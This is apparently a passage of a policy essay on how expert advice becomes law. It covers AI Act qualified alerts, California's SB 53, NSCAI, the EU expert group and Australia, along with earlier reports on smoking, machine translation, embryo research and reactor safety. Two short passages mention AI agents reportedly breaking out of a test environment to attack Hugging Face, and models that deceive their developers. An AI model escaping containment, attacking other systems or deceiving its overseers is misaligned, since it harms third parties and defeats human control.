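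A later case shows that a favourable opinion doesn't automatically compel action either. Two drug companies had claimed compensation over the Commission's handling of a residue limit for the hormone progesterone. In *Commission of the European Communities v CEVA Santé Animale SA* (2005), the European Court of Justice faulted the lower court for not explaining why the Commission had been obliged to follow its committee's opinion.

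The EPA set weaker limits than its experts advised, whereas the Council took a stricter position than its experts did. The duty to give reasons applies in both directions, which matters for AI because politicians may want to restrict a model that an expert body finds safe enough. Under Pfizer, politicians can act before the harm is proved, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk. An EU ban on a type of AI model might therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge if it rested on theory alone, and would be easier to defend if tests of existing models also supported it.

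### Qualified alerts under the AI Act

Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, provides for a scientific panel of experts to support enforcement. The Commission selects the members, who must have no ties to AI providers that compromise their independence, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publish declarations of interest. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

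Under Article 90 the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. It may do so when it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Article 51 conditions for the class with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Gladstone's illustrative fourth tier began at the same figure, but in the EU a model above it stays legal and is subject to duties such as testing and incident reporting. An alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and identify a contact at the company concerned.

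If the panel suspects that a new model can break out of its test environment and attack other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, it can alert the Commission. After informing the board of member states' representatives, the Commission may then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model itself. If the evaluation gives serious grounds for concern, the Commission may require the developer to reduce the risk. It may also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

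Under Article 90, the Commission "may" act on an alert, but it does not have to. The article does not require it to open an investigation, publish the alert, or tell the public why it did nothing. The Commission can also investigate or classify a model on its own initiative, without an alert. An alert mainly makes inaction harder to excuse later, because the Commission could no longer claim that its own experts had failed to warn it.

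If the Commission does act, it must state its reasons. A developer whose model it restricts could ask the EU courts to annul the measure, and could rely on Pfizer if the panel had advised against the restriction. A member of the public who thinks the Commission ignored a sound alert would have a weaker case. There may be no legal act to challenge, and a claim for unlawful failure to act normally requires a duty to act, which the word "may" does not create. The Clean Air Act treats the two sides more evenly because its five-year reviews produce a decision that either can challenge. A similar deadline in the AI Act, requiring the Commission to decide on each alert within, for example, three months and to give its reasons, would largely remove this imbalance while leaving the decision with the Commission.

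Article 90 began to apply only on 2 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the panel had used the power by the end of that year. The article does not require alerts to be announced, so the panel could have issued one without the public knowing.

The table runs roughly from the weakest duty to the strongest.

| Document | What officials owe it | Remedy if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor's report | No reply and no reasons | None, unless an agency ignores important evidence when it makes a rule |
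| An advisory committee's report to an American agency | No reply under the Federal Advisory Committee Act; balanced membership and open meetings | A lawsuit over how officials formed or ran the committee |
| A qualified alert under the EU's AI Act | No duty in Article 90 to act or to answer publicly | Little against inaction; a developer can challenge measures taken against it |
| A public report to the President by a presidential advisory committee | Proposals for action or reasons for inaction, sent to Congress within a year | None named in the section; pressure from Congress |
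| A recommendation by the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee | Reasons for any important difference, in both the proposed and the final rule | A court can send the rule back to the EPA |
| An EU scientific committee's opinion that an institution rejects when it adopts a measure | Specific reasons of a comparable scientific level | An EU court can annul the measure |

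## When AI studies became law, and when they did not

Requiring a government to give reasons for rejecting advice can make the advice awkward to ignore, but a recommendation becomes binding only when someone with the power to legislate writes it into law. In 2025, California's legislature did this with parts of an expert report on frontier AI, copying some of its sentences. The United States Congress and the European Union also turned advice on AI into law, in different ways. Australia's government took expert advice and proposed binding rules, but later dropped them.

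### California: a veto, a report and a second bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophes caused by large AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. They would also have had to be able to switch off models under their control. The bill would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them.

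Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it would give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted any Californian rules to be based on "empirical evidence and science". CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

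The same month, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, to prepare a report on how the state should govern AI. Their working group released a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final text on 17 June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles for legislators and declined to argue "for or against any particular piece of legislation". By then Wiener had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature.

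The California report carries a different notice from the AI studies described earlier. Bommasani and colleagues state that their work does not represent the positions of their institutions, which include Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie. The notice does not mention the state or the governor who requested the report.

SB 53 changed a great deal in the legislature. Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025 and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That version, passed three weeks before the final report came out, protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July, Wiener announced that he was expanding the bill based on the working group's recommendations. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, records that amendments in the Assembly,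 the lower house, added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which created duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The Senate accepted the changes by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What the legislators copied and what they cut

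SB 53 opens with findings in which the legislature explains why it acted. In AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), finding (e), on aligning incentives, repeats the working group's fourth principle word for word. Findings (d), (g), (h) and (i) are shortened or lightly edited versions of four other principles. In finding (c), the legislature also declares that the working group "has recommended sound principles", which is an endorsement in the strict sense, and a rare one because it is in a statute.

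The sixth principle names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key means of increasing transparency. The legislators kept the first and last of these in finding (h) but removed third-party evaluations. The fifth principle recommends transparency "as part of a trust-but-verify approach", a phrase the legislators also removed. Both cuts removed the idea that someone other than the developer should check the developer's claims.

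The operative sections follow the same pattern.

| What Bommasani and colleagues advised | What SB 53 requires | What the legislators left out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose more about their safety practices and testing | Large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model (section 22757.12) | Disclosure of how developers obtain training data and how people use the models |
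| Outsiders should be able to evaluate models | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors (section 22757.12) | Any duty to use one, and legal protection for independent researchers |
| Governments should collect reports of harm, starting with a narrow definition | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days; members of the public may report them too (section 22757.13) | A power for the state agency to widen the definition |
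| The law should protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Developers may not punish risk-management staff who report catastrophic dangers (Labor Code, section 1107.1) | Contractors, and employees in other roles |
| Thresholds should suit their purpose and change with the technology | The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a state department reviews the definitions every year (sections 22757.11 and 22757.14) | A power to change the threshold without a new law |

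Some of these omissions matter less than others. Bommasani and colleagues raised the question of covering contractors without firmly recommending it, and an older section of the Labor Code still protects employees in general when they report violations. The loss of third-party evaluation is more serious. Bommasani and colleagues had called it "essential" because developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their own models. They also noted that companies' terms of service can deter independent researchers, who risk bans or lawsuits for testing a model's safety, and proposed a legal safe harbour for such work. Under SB 53, a large developer can comply with this part of the Act without hiring an outside assessor, as long as it truthfully publishes that it hired none. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe,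 lists third-party audits and a mandatory "kill switch" among the proposals that legislators dropped.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would therefore not have qualified on that ground, although a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might cover some such cases. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting narrowly because reporting systems in other fields had collected too much noise. But they expected officials to review the reports and revise the criteria, and suggested giving agencies the authority to do so.

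The threshold is harder to reconcile with Newsom's veto. In 2024 he rejected a bill that selected models by size, and in 2025 he signed one that does the same. Bommasani and colleagues had called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and described four possible bases for them: the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's abilities, and its impact on users. The legislators combined the first two, applying the Act to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserving the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In finding (n), they answered the governor's earlier objection by conceding that smaller models may become dangerous and may then need another law.

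From SB 1047 to SB 53, the consequences of crossing the threshold changed much more than the threshold itself. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information and to keep the promises in their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers had less reason to fight SB 53 than SB 1047 because, as the legislature noted, the major ones were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes.

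The copied sentences prove that the drafters used the report, while there is no such proof for the federal measures that resemble Gladstone's proposals. California might still have passed a law without the report, since Wiener had already included safety plans, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in SB 1047. The report most likely affected which of his ideas he kept. It gave him a list of measures approved by experts the governor had chosen, and the governor, who had demanded evidence, would have found it awkward to veto them.

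### A commission that wrote its own clauses

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was closer to legislators from the start, because Congress created it in the annual defence authorisation act passed in August 2018. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) explained that members of the administration and the chairs of House and Senate committees would appoint up to 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

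According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, the commissioners had already issued an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and two further memorandums. They also supplied draft legislative text and draft executive orders. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees that the drafts were meant to help the President and Congress "move rapidly". Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so a member who liked a proposal had a bill to put it in.

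The best available count of the commission's recommendations that became law comes from the commission itself. Tara Rigler, its former spokesperson, told The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) that lawmakers had put 19 of them into the defence act for 2021. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* gives the commission's figure as "over 19". The Batch also claimed that the recommendations had entered more than 190 laws in 2021, which cannot be right because Congress enacted fewer than 100 laws that year.

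The 2021 defence act became law on 1 January, two months before the final report appeared, so all 19 recommendations must have come from the commission's earlier work. The commission then spent its last months aiming for the next act. Yll Bajraktari, the executive director, told Defense Daily that they had about six months to see some of the "low-hanging fruit" carried out. In the *FY22 NDAA Executive Summary*, a congressional committee wrote that its bill implemented "a number of" the commission's recommendations and noted that it had established the commission. CNAS (2021) counted "several" in the resulting act. The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021, before that act passed.

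This kind of count treats all recommendations as equal. The 19 included training for government personnel officers and a way of assessing recruits' computational thinking. Schmidt and colleagues also wanted the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, a far larger commitment. Enactment also does not guarantee that an idea works. According to Rigler, the commission's concerns led the State Department to decide in January 2021 to form a cyberspace bureau, but government auditors found that the department had not explained how the bureau would avoid interfering with similar work at another agency.

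The content of the commission's advice helps to explain its success. Most of it called for the government to buy more AI, fund more research and train more people, which few companies would oppose. Executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle sat on the commission, and some members' firms competed for Pentagon contracts. EPIC, a privacy organisation, criticised the commission for putting off the question of regulation and not endorsing a ban on autonomous weapons. Supporters saw the detail of the advice as its strength. Martijn Rasser of CNAS, quoted in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (Simonite, 2021), called it "a very concrete, strategic plan". It is unclear whether draft clauses would have helped as much if they had restricted the companies.

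### Seven principles in a recital

The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence drafted no bill, but it advised the European Commission, which has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. The Commission appointed the group's 52 members in June 2018 from universities, companies and civil society. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

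The guidelines carry a notice that they do not reflect an official position of the Commission. On the day they appeared, the Commission welcomed their seven requirements in a separate communication, for which the commissioners took responsibility. The experts' notice therefore remained accurate.

Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate to lead the Commission, promised that July to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. The result in February 2020 was a white paper, a consultation document that sets out options for a law. In it the Commission compared the seven requirements with existing law and concluded that rules in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Ethical advice became a legislative plan at this step, because the Commission used the guidelines as a checklist for finding gaps in the law. The Commission proposed the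 AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

Several articles on high-risk AI systems correspond to the guidelines. Article 10 covers data governance, Article 13 transparency, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Recital 27 mentions the guidelines and lists their seven requirements, which it describes as "non-binding ethical principles".

A recital is a numbered paragraph before the articles of an EU law that explains the legislators' reasons. The European Court of Justice has held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule, and no one can rely on a recital to depart from what an article provides. Suppose a regulator and a company disagree about how closely a person must supervise a system that screens job applicants. Article 14 governs the dispute, and a judge who finds its wording unclear may consult recital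 27 to see what the legislators intended. But a regulator could not fine the company for neglecting "societal and environmental well-being" merely because the recital names it. On environmental impact, the Act relies largely on the voluntary codes of conduct that Article 95 encourages, and recital 27 says the principles should serve as a basis for those codes.

The guidelines therefore have three kinds of legal standing. Some of the seven requirements cover the same subjects as binding articles, others mostly support voluntary codes, and all seven can help a court interpret the Act.

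The group also disagreed about how firm to be. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that the final guidelines had replaced the "red lines" of earlier drafts, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow, with softer language about critical concerns. He blamed industry's influence. In a second report that June, however, the group recommended banning mass scoring of citizens, and Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits social scoring along with several other practices. The process that began with voluntary ethics guidelines therefore led to some bans, though the Commission, the member states and the European Parliament argued over them for years after the experts had finished.

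### Australia's guardrails

Australia's government got as far as a detailed proposal. In January 2024 it concluded that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm from AI, and the next month it appointed a temporary group of 12 experts to advise on "guardrails", or binding safeguards. In September Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, proposed ten guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human control and record-keeping. His paper offered three legal routes: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law to guide those amendments, or passing a separate AI Act. Husic did not choose among them, and no bill followed.

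He lost his ministry after the election of May 2025. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had identified the gaps in existing law. The Treasurer had requested the Commission's inquiry, so the government now had commissioned advice on both sides. Ministers could set the 2024 proposal aside without seeming to reject expert advice.

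Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the proposed mandatory guardrails. The government argued that Australia already had strong and largely technology-neutral laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, and that existing regulators knew their own sectors best. It wanted to attract investment and spread the use of AI, and it promised an AI Safety Institute to watch for new risks and advise on gaps. Critics replied that most of those laws apply only after somebody has been harmed, whereas the guardrails would have made companies test systems beforehand. The government had said much the same in January 2024. Husic, by then a backbencher, continued to argue for a single law covering the whole economy.

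The case for waiting is stronger than it appears from the reversal, because a review of gaps could show which of the ten guardrails would duplicate existing duties. But the plan set no deadline for a decision, so the government could put it off indefinitely.

### Five conditions, four cases

| | California | NSCAI | EU expert group | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor with power to legislate | A governor who could veto, and a senator with a bill | Congressional committees | The European Commission | A minister, until May 2025 |
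| Pending bill | SB 53 | The annual defence act | None until 2021 | None |
| Draft legal text from the experts | None, but legislators copied the principles | Yes | None | None in the 2024 proposal |
| Timing | Final report three months before the last votes | Advice in time for each year's act | Guidelines months before a promise to legislate | Proposal eight months before an election |
| Industry's position | Divided, and milder than on SB 1047 | Largely favourable, with executives as members | Companies had seats in the group | Business groups mostly preferred existing law |
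| Result | An Act in 2025 | 19 recommendations in one act, by the commission's count | Binding articles and a recital in 2024 | No guardrails |

A pending bill sped up legislation in California and Congress, but the EU legislated without one. Congress also had useful draft text from its experts, which California and the EU lacked. The three laws differ most clearly from Australia's failed attempt in having a sponsor who could legislate and who stayed in place. Wiener was still in California's Senate, the congressional committees outlasted their commission, and the European Commission kept its plan when its president changed. In Australia, Husic's successor had not published the guardrails and had less at stake in them. Gladstone's action plan also fits this pattern, because it went to a department that could not legislate.

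This is only a reasonable hypothesis. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so four cases leave most combinations unobserved, and the one failure differs from the successes in several ways at once. The conditions also affect each other. A government that already intends to legislate is more likely to commission a report, keep a bill moving and invite drafting, and its intention then explains both the report and the law. Industry's position also depends on a bill's content, since companies that fought liability in SB 1047 had less reason to fight publication duties in SB 53.

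The successes were also unequal. California enacted its experts' wording without the outside checks they had thought essential, and the commission in Washington had its greatest measurable success with advice that mostly asked the government to spend. Australia's proposal would have put binding duties on companies across the economy, which is harder to pass. A better test would compare many reports that asked for equally demanding rules, some with a lasting sponsor and some without.

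## Earlier assessments that changed rules or funding

Older reports on smoking, machine translation and embryo research changed laws or public spending. Decades of records show what officials were already planning when each was published, which makes it easier than in the AI cases to tell whether a report caused a change or was used to justify one already planned. All three had large effects, so they are not evidence of how often expert advice succeeds.

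### Smoking and health, 1962 to 1964

The United States government had linked cigarettes to cancer before it commissioned its report on smoking. Leroy Burney, who led the Public Health Service in the late 1950s, was the first Surgeon General to state publicly that smoking caused lung cancer, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. No regulation followed, and health organisations then asked President Kennedy for a committee. In a letter quoted in AJMC's *Surgeon General's Smoking and Health Turns 50*, they hoped for a solution that would "interfere least with the freedom of industry or the happiness of individuals". Burney's successor, Luther Terry, set up the committee after a reporter raised the subject with Kennedy in 1962.

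The tobacco companies helped choose the committee's members. Donald Shopland, who began working on the Surgeon General's reports in 1962, told the Cancer History Project that two industry representatives joined government agencies, health charities and the American Medical Association in setting the selection criteria. Each organisation could also veto candidates. The ten men chosen were experts in their own fields, but none specialised in smoking and health. This excluded the people who knew the subject best, but it also made it harder for the companies to call the committee biased. Terry chaired the committee but took no direct part in its discussions. The members still came under pressure from the industry and from inside government, and at one point they threatened to resign together.

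The US Surgeon General's advisory committee on smoking reviewed over 7,000 scientific articles with help from more than 150 consultants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. It did no experiments of its own. Many of the studies compared smokers with non-smokers, which cannot prove cause by itself because smokers may differ in other ways. The committee therefore asked whether the studies agreed, how strong the link was, how specific it was to a disease, whether the smoking came first, and whether the link fitted other evidence. It concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and was the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. It also held smoking responsible for a death rate 70 per cent higher among smokers than among non-smokers. On policy, it wrote only that the hazard was serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action",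 which it did not specify.

Terry released the report on Saturday 11 January 1964, a day he chose to limit the effect on the stock market and to reach the Sunday papers. About 200 reporters had an hour to read it before they questioned him and the members of the advisory committee. The title page named the committee, but Terry had endorsed the report as Surgeon General, and Americans came to know it as the Surgeon General's report.

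Two days later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was planning comprehensive curbs on cigarette advertising, according to Realtime1960s' *FTC Plans Curbs on Cigarette Ads* (1964). The FTC could use the finding to act under its existing powers, because an advertisement that omits a known danger can be deceptive. After hearings, it issued a rule in June. The Schaffer Library of Drug Policy gives the FTC's suggested warning that smoking "is Dangerous to Health" and "May Cause Death from Cancer and Other Diseases". The rule required a warning on packets from January 1965 and in advertisements from July.

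The industry won a postponement and then persuaded Congress to replace the rule. Under the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 27 July 1965, packets had to state that smoking "May be Hazardous to Your Health". The new warning did not mention death or cancer, and advertisements needed no warning. Congress barred the FTC from requiring one through June 1969, according to the Congressional Research Service, and stopped states and cities from adding their own. Another declared purpose of the Act was to protect commerce "to the maximum extent consistent with this declared policy" of informing the public, and that wording is still in the U.S. Code (2008). Congress did not pass a stronger warning until 1970. It began "The Surgeon General Has Determined", so every packet presented the finding as official.

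The FTC already considered cigarette advertising a problem before the committee reported. TIME's *New Rules for Cigarettes* describes how the commission, tired of pursuing misleading advertisements one at a time, had earlier issued "suggested" rules for the whole industry. By 1960 it had also negotiated an agreement to stop advertising tar and nicotine levels, according to the National Cancer Institute. The report probably determined when the FTC acted and how far it dared to go, since the commission could now cite scientists whom the companies had been free to reject as committee members. Burney had reached much the same conclusion about lung cancer but could not cite such a panel. The report also contributed indirectly to the weaker Act, which the industry sought in order to escape the FTC's rule.

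### Machine translation, 1964 to 1966

Officials could act on the machine translation report without a new law, because it concerned money they already controlled. For about a decade, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for research on translating foreign texts by computer. In October 1963, the foundation's director asked the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three agencies, to form a committee, for which the agencies paid $59,000. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

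The ALPAC committee was made up mostly of linguists and computer scientists, with one psychologist, John Carroll. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The committee heard from active machine translation researchers, but none were members.

The National Academy of Sciences report *Language and Machines* (1966), by Pierce and his colleagues, gave two possible reasons for funding machine translation research. It might be good science, or it might soon make translation cheaper or better. They concluded that the agencies had mostly funded it for the second reason, and judged the field on that basis. They found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. All government translation cost about $13 million a year, whereas the agencies had spent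 some $20 million on machine translation research in ten years.

The committee compared the price and speed of human translation with those of the Air Force's system, in which editors corrected a computer's output.

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Publications Research Service (freelance translators) | $16, counted in English | 15 days for 50 pages |
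| Contractors to the Air Force | $33, counted in Russian | Usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| The Air Force's computer, with human editing | $36, counted in Russian | 109 days on average |
| The Air Force's own translators | $40, counted in Russian | No figure |

These prices are not quite comparable. A Russian text usually becomes longer in English, so the freelance service saved somewhat less money than it appears to. But the computer's price left out overheads and the cost of the equipment, while the contractors' price included their overheads.

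The evidence on quality was more mixed. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing the machine translations reduced those gaps to 3, 11 and 13 per cent. The committee also asked seven scientific editors to rank ten translations, five from the freelance service and five from the Air Force. The freelance translations scored 2,350 points and the Air Force's scored 1,500. The committee's main text called the freelance work "superior", although Carroll had calculated that the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

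The report concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It still recommended that the government fund computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) as a science and pay for practical aids to human translators. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, passed on a fear that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation. The Academy printed his letter at the front, with Pierce's estimate that such research deserved $2.5 million to $3 million a year. The letter, like Gladstone's warning that its thresholds were only examples, could not help people who didn't read it.

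The agencies were not required to reply to the committee. Hutchins argues that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose" and found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation.

Some of the decline came before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Georgetown's, which the committee criticised by name, received nothing after 1963. The Air Force, the largest funder, cut its spending from $2,045,000 in the 1964 financial year to $680,000 in 1965, before Pierce submitted the report that August. But it had spent only $600,000 in 1963, so the drop may only reflect an unusually high 1964. A few projects outlasted the report, including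 one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975. The agencies were probably losing patience already, and the report turned their doubts into a public judgement that was hard to reverse.

Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical. His main complaint is that it considered only the American government's need to read Russian and ignored commerce, other languages and other users, while work continued in Europe and Japan. He also thinks the research actually cost nearer $12 million or $13 million, since the larger figure included computer equipment and a linguistics project that few people regarded as machine translation. Research can be worth funding even if it brings no short-term savings. The committee recognised this for linguistics but saw no practical reason to keep paying for translation by computer.

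Britain's Lighthill report on AI, published in 1973, also preceded a fall in funding that no rule required. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* explains that the Science Research Council, the country's main funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for a survey to help it decide on grant requests. Lighthill was not an AI specialist and called the result a "personal view" in the text reproduced in Complex Events' *Lighthill Report*. He supported research on automation but harshly criticised other branches, including robotics. *What is science for?* (2020) reconsiders his report, which others have treated as a major cause of the slowdown in AI research. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) says the council was already worried that the field was not delivering results, and questions how independent the report was. It is therefore at least as plausible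 here as with ALPAC that the report served as cover for cuts.

### Embryo research, 1982 to 1990

British ministers had no settled policy to justify when they set up an inquiry into human fertilisation in July 1982. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, had been born four years earlier, and no statute covered the embryos that clinics and laboratories were now creating. In the terms of reference, ministers asked what "policies and safeguards" the country should apply, so the inquiry's members had to make recommendations as well as findings.

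The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a committee of 16 that included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and one leading embryo researcher, Anne McLaren. Its report, the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), contains 64 recommendations. The committee considered the creation of a statutory licensing body by far the most urgent. It also recommended making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

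The committee conceded that development is continuous, with "no one single identifiable stage" at which research must stop, but it wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had proposed 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, and the British Medical Association had proposed 14. A limit based only on the capacity to feel pain would have allowed research for about three weeks or more. The committee chose 14 days, just before the primitive streak appears at about day 15. The streak is the first visible sign of the body's layout. Its formation is the last stage at which an embryo can split into identical twins, so it marks the start of an individual's development.

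The members disagreed openly about embryo research. Three of them, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, wanted to ban all experiments on embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but objected to creating embryos for research. Only nine of the 16 members therefore supported the recommendation to allow both. Two members, one of them also among the four, published a third dissent, arguing that licensed non-profit agencies should be allowed to arrange surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else. All 16 still signed the main report.

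Six ministers presented the Warnock report to Parliament, and it came out on 18 July 1984, as the social services secretary, Norman Fowler, announced (Hansard, 1984). Presenting a report does not commit ministers to its contents. Johnson (1984) wrote in *Bossing the embryos* that the press mostly liked it, and quoted the *Guardian*'s description of it as "calm and balanced". In the House of Lords that October, the Marquess of Reading argued that the whole question depended on the embryo's moral status (Hansard, *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*).

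Parliament dealt with surrogacy within a year. It banned commercial agencies but not the non-profit ones that the majority had also wanted to outlaw, so on this point the law was closer to the dissent. Parliament took six years to settle the question of embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill to prohibit it, which failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority the same year. In 1987 the government published plans that gave Parliament a choice of two clauses, one banning research and the other permitting it under licence. The Commons voted by 364 to 193 to permit it in April 1990.

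The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the licensing body and made the 14-day limit law. It forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as appearing no later than the end of the fourteenth day, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. In Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*, Warnock named the regulator and the limit as the two best things the committee had done.

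The report can hardly have been cover for a decision ministers had already made, since they had left the central choice to Parliament. The committee shouldn't be credited with regulation itself, because the public wanted some control and the medical profession had begun to organise its own. Its influence is clearest in the details. It chose 14 days from several plausible limits, explained the choice, and gave supporters of research something to defend against a ban. The limit also restricted scientists little at first, because nobody could then grow embryos for that long. According to Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*, researchers later managed 13 days, which led some to ask for an extension.

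### What Gladstone's report lacked

Official adoption of the text mattered most for smoking. Terry put his name to the committee's conclusions, whereas Gladstone's report carried a disclaimer. But reports could change rules or funding without official adoption. The funders of machine translation never had to say they agreed with Pierce, and British ministers stayed neutral on embryo research throughout.

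All three reports reached people who faced a decision they had the power to make. The FTC wanted to control cigarette advertising, three agencies had research budgets to set, and members of Parliament were facing a serious attempt to ban embryo research. Gladstone's client only had to decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored, and it could not create the regulator that Harris and colleagues proposed.

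The advice was also easy to act on. A government can require a warning on packets, and an agency can stop renewing grants. Legislators could copy Warnock's numerical limit into law, and inspectors could check compliance. The limit also stayed meaningful without revision because the pace of embryo development doesn't change, whereas Gladstone's ceiling on computing power would have needed adjusting as algorithms improved.

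## Earlier assessments that were disowned, misread or overruled

Officials acted at least partly on the advice they received about smoking, machine translation and embryo research. In the cases below, they also had expert reports, but policy departed from the findings. The American nuclear regulator praised a study of reactor accidents, then withdrew some of that praise three years later. For seven years, British ministers repeated only the reassuring part of a report on cattle disease. Later ministers consulted an expert council on drugs, as the law required, but acted against its advice.

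### The odds of a core melt

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely serious reactor accidents were. It wanted a basis for advising Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. The final report, the Reactor Safety Study or WASH-1400, came out on 30 October 1975. By then the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulating reactors.

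No large American water-cooled reactor had suffered a core melt, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts, so the team estimated the probability of one from the failure rates of parts. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backward from the failure of a safety system to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human mistakes that could cause it.

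Suppose, for illustration, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, and the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. Multiplying the two gives one core melt in 100,000 years by that route. Rasmussen's team added up the results for many such routes at two power stations, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated one core melt for every 20,000 years that a reactor runs. For the 100 reactors the country expected to have, that meant one melt about every 200 years.

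The team calculated that most meltdowns would cause few or no early deaths. A disaster also required a failure of the containment building, unfavourable weather and a large population downwind. The team estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen once in a million years across all 100 reactors. A table in the executive summary gave this figure beside those for other disasters, and it equalled the chance of a meteorite killing as many people.

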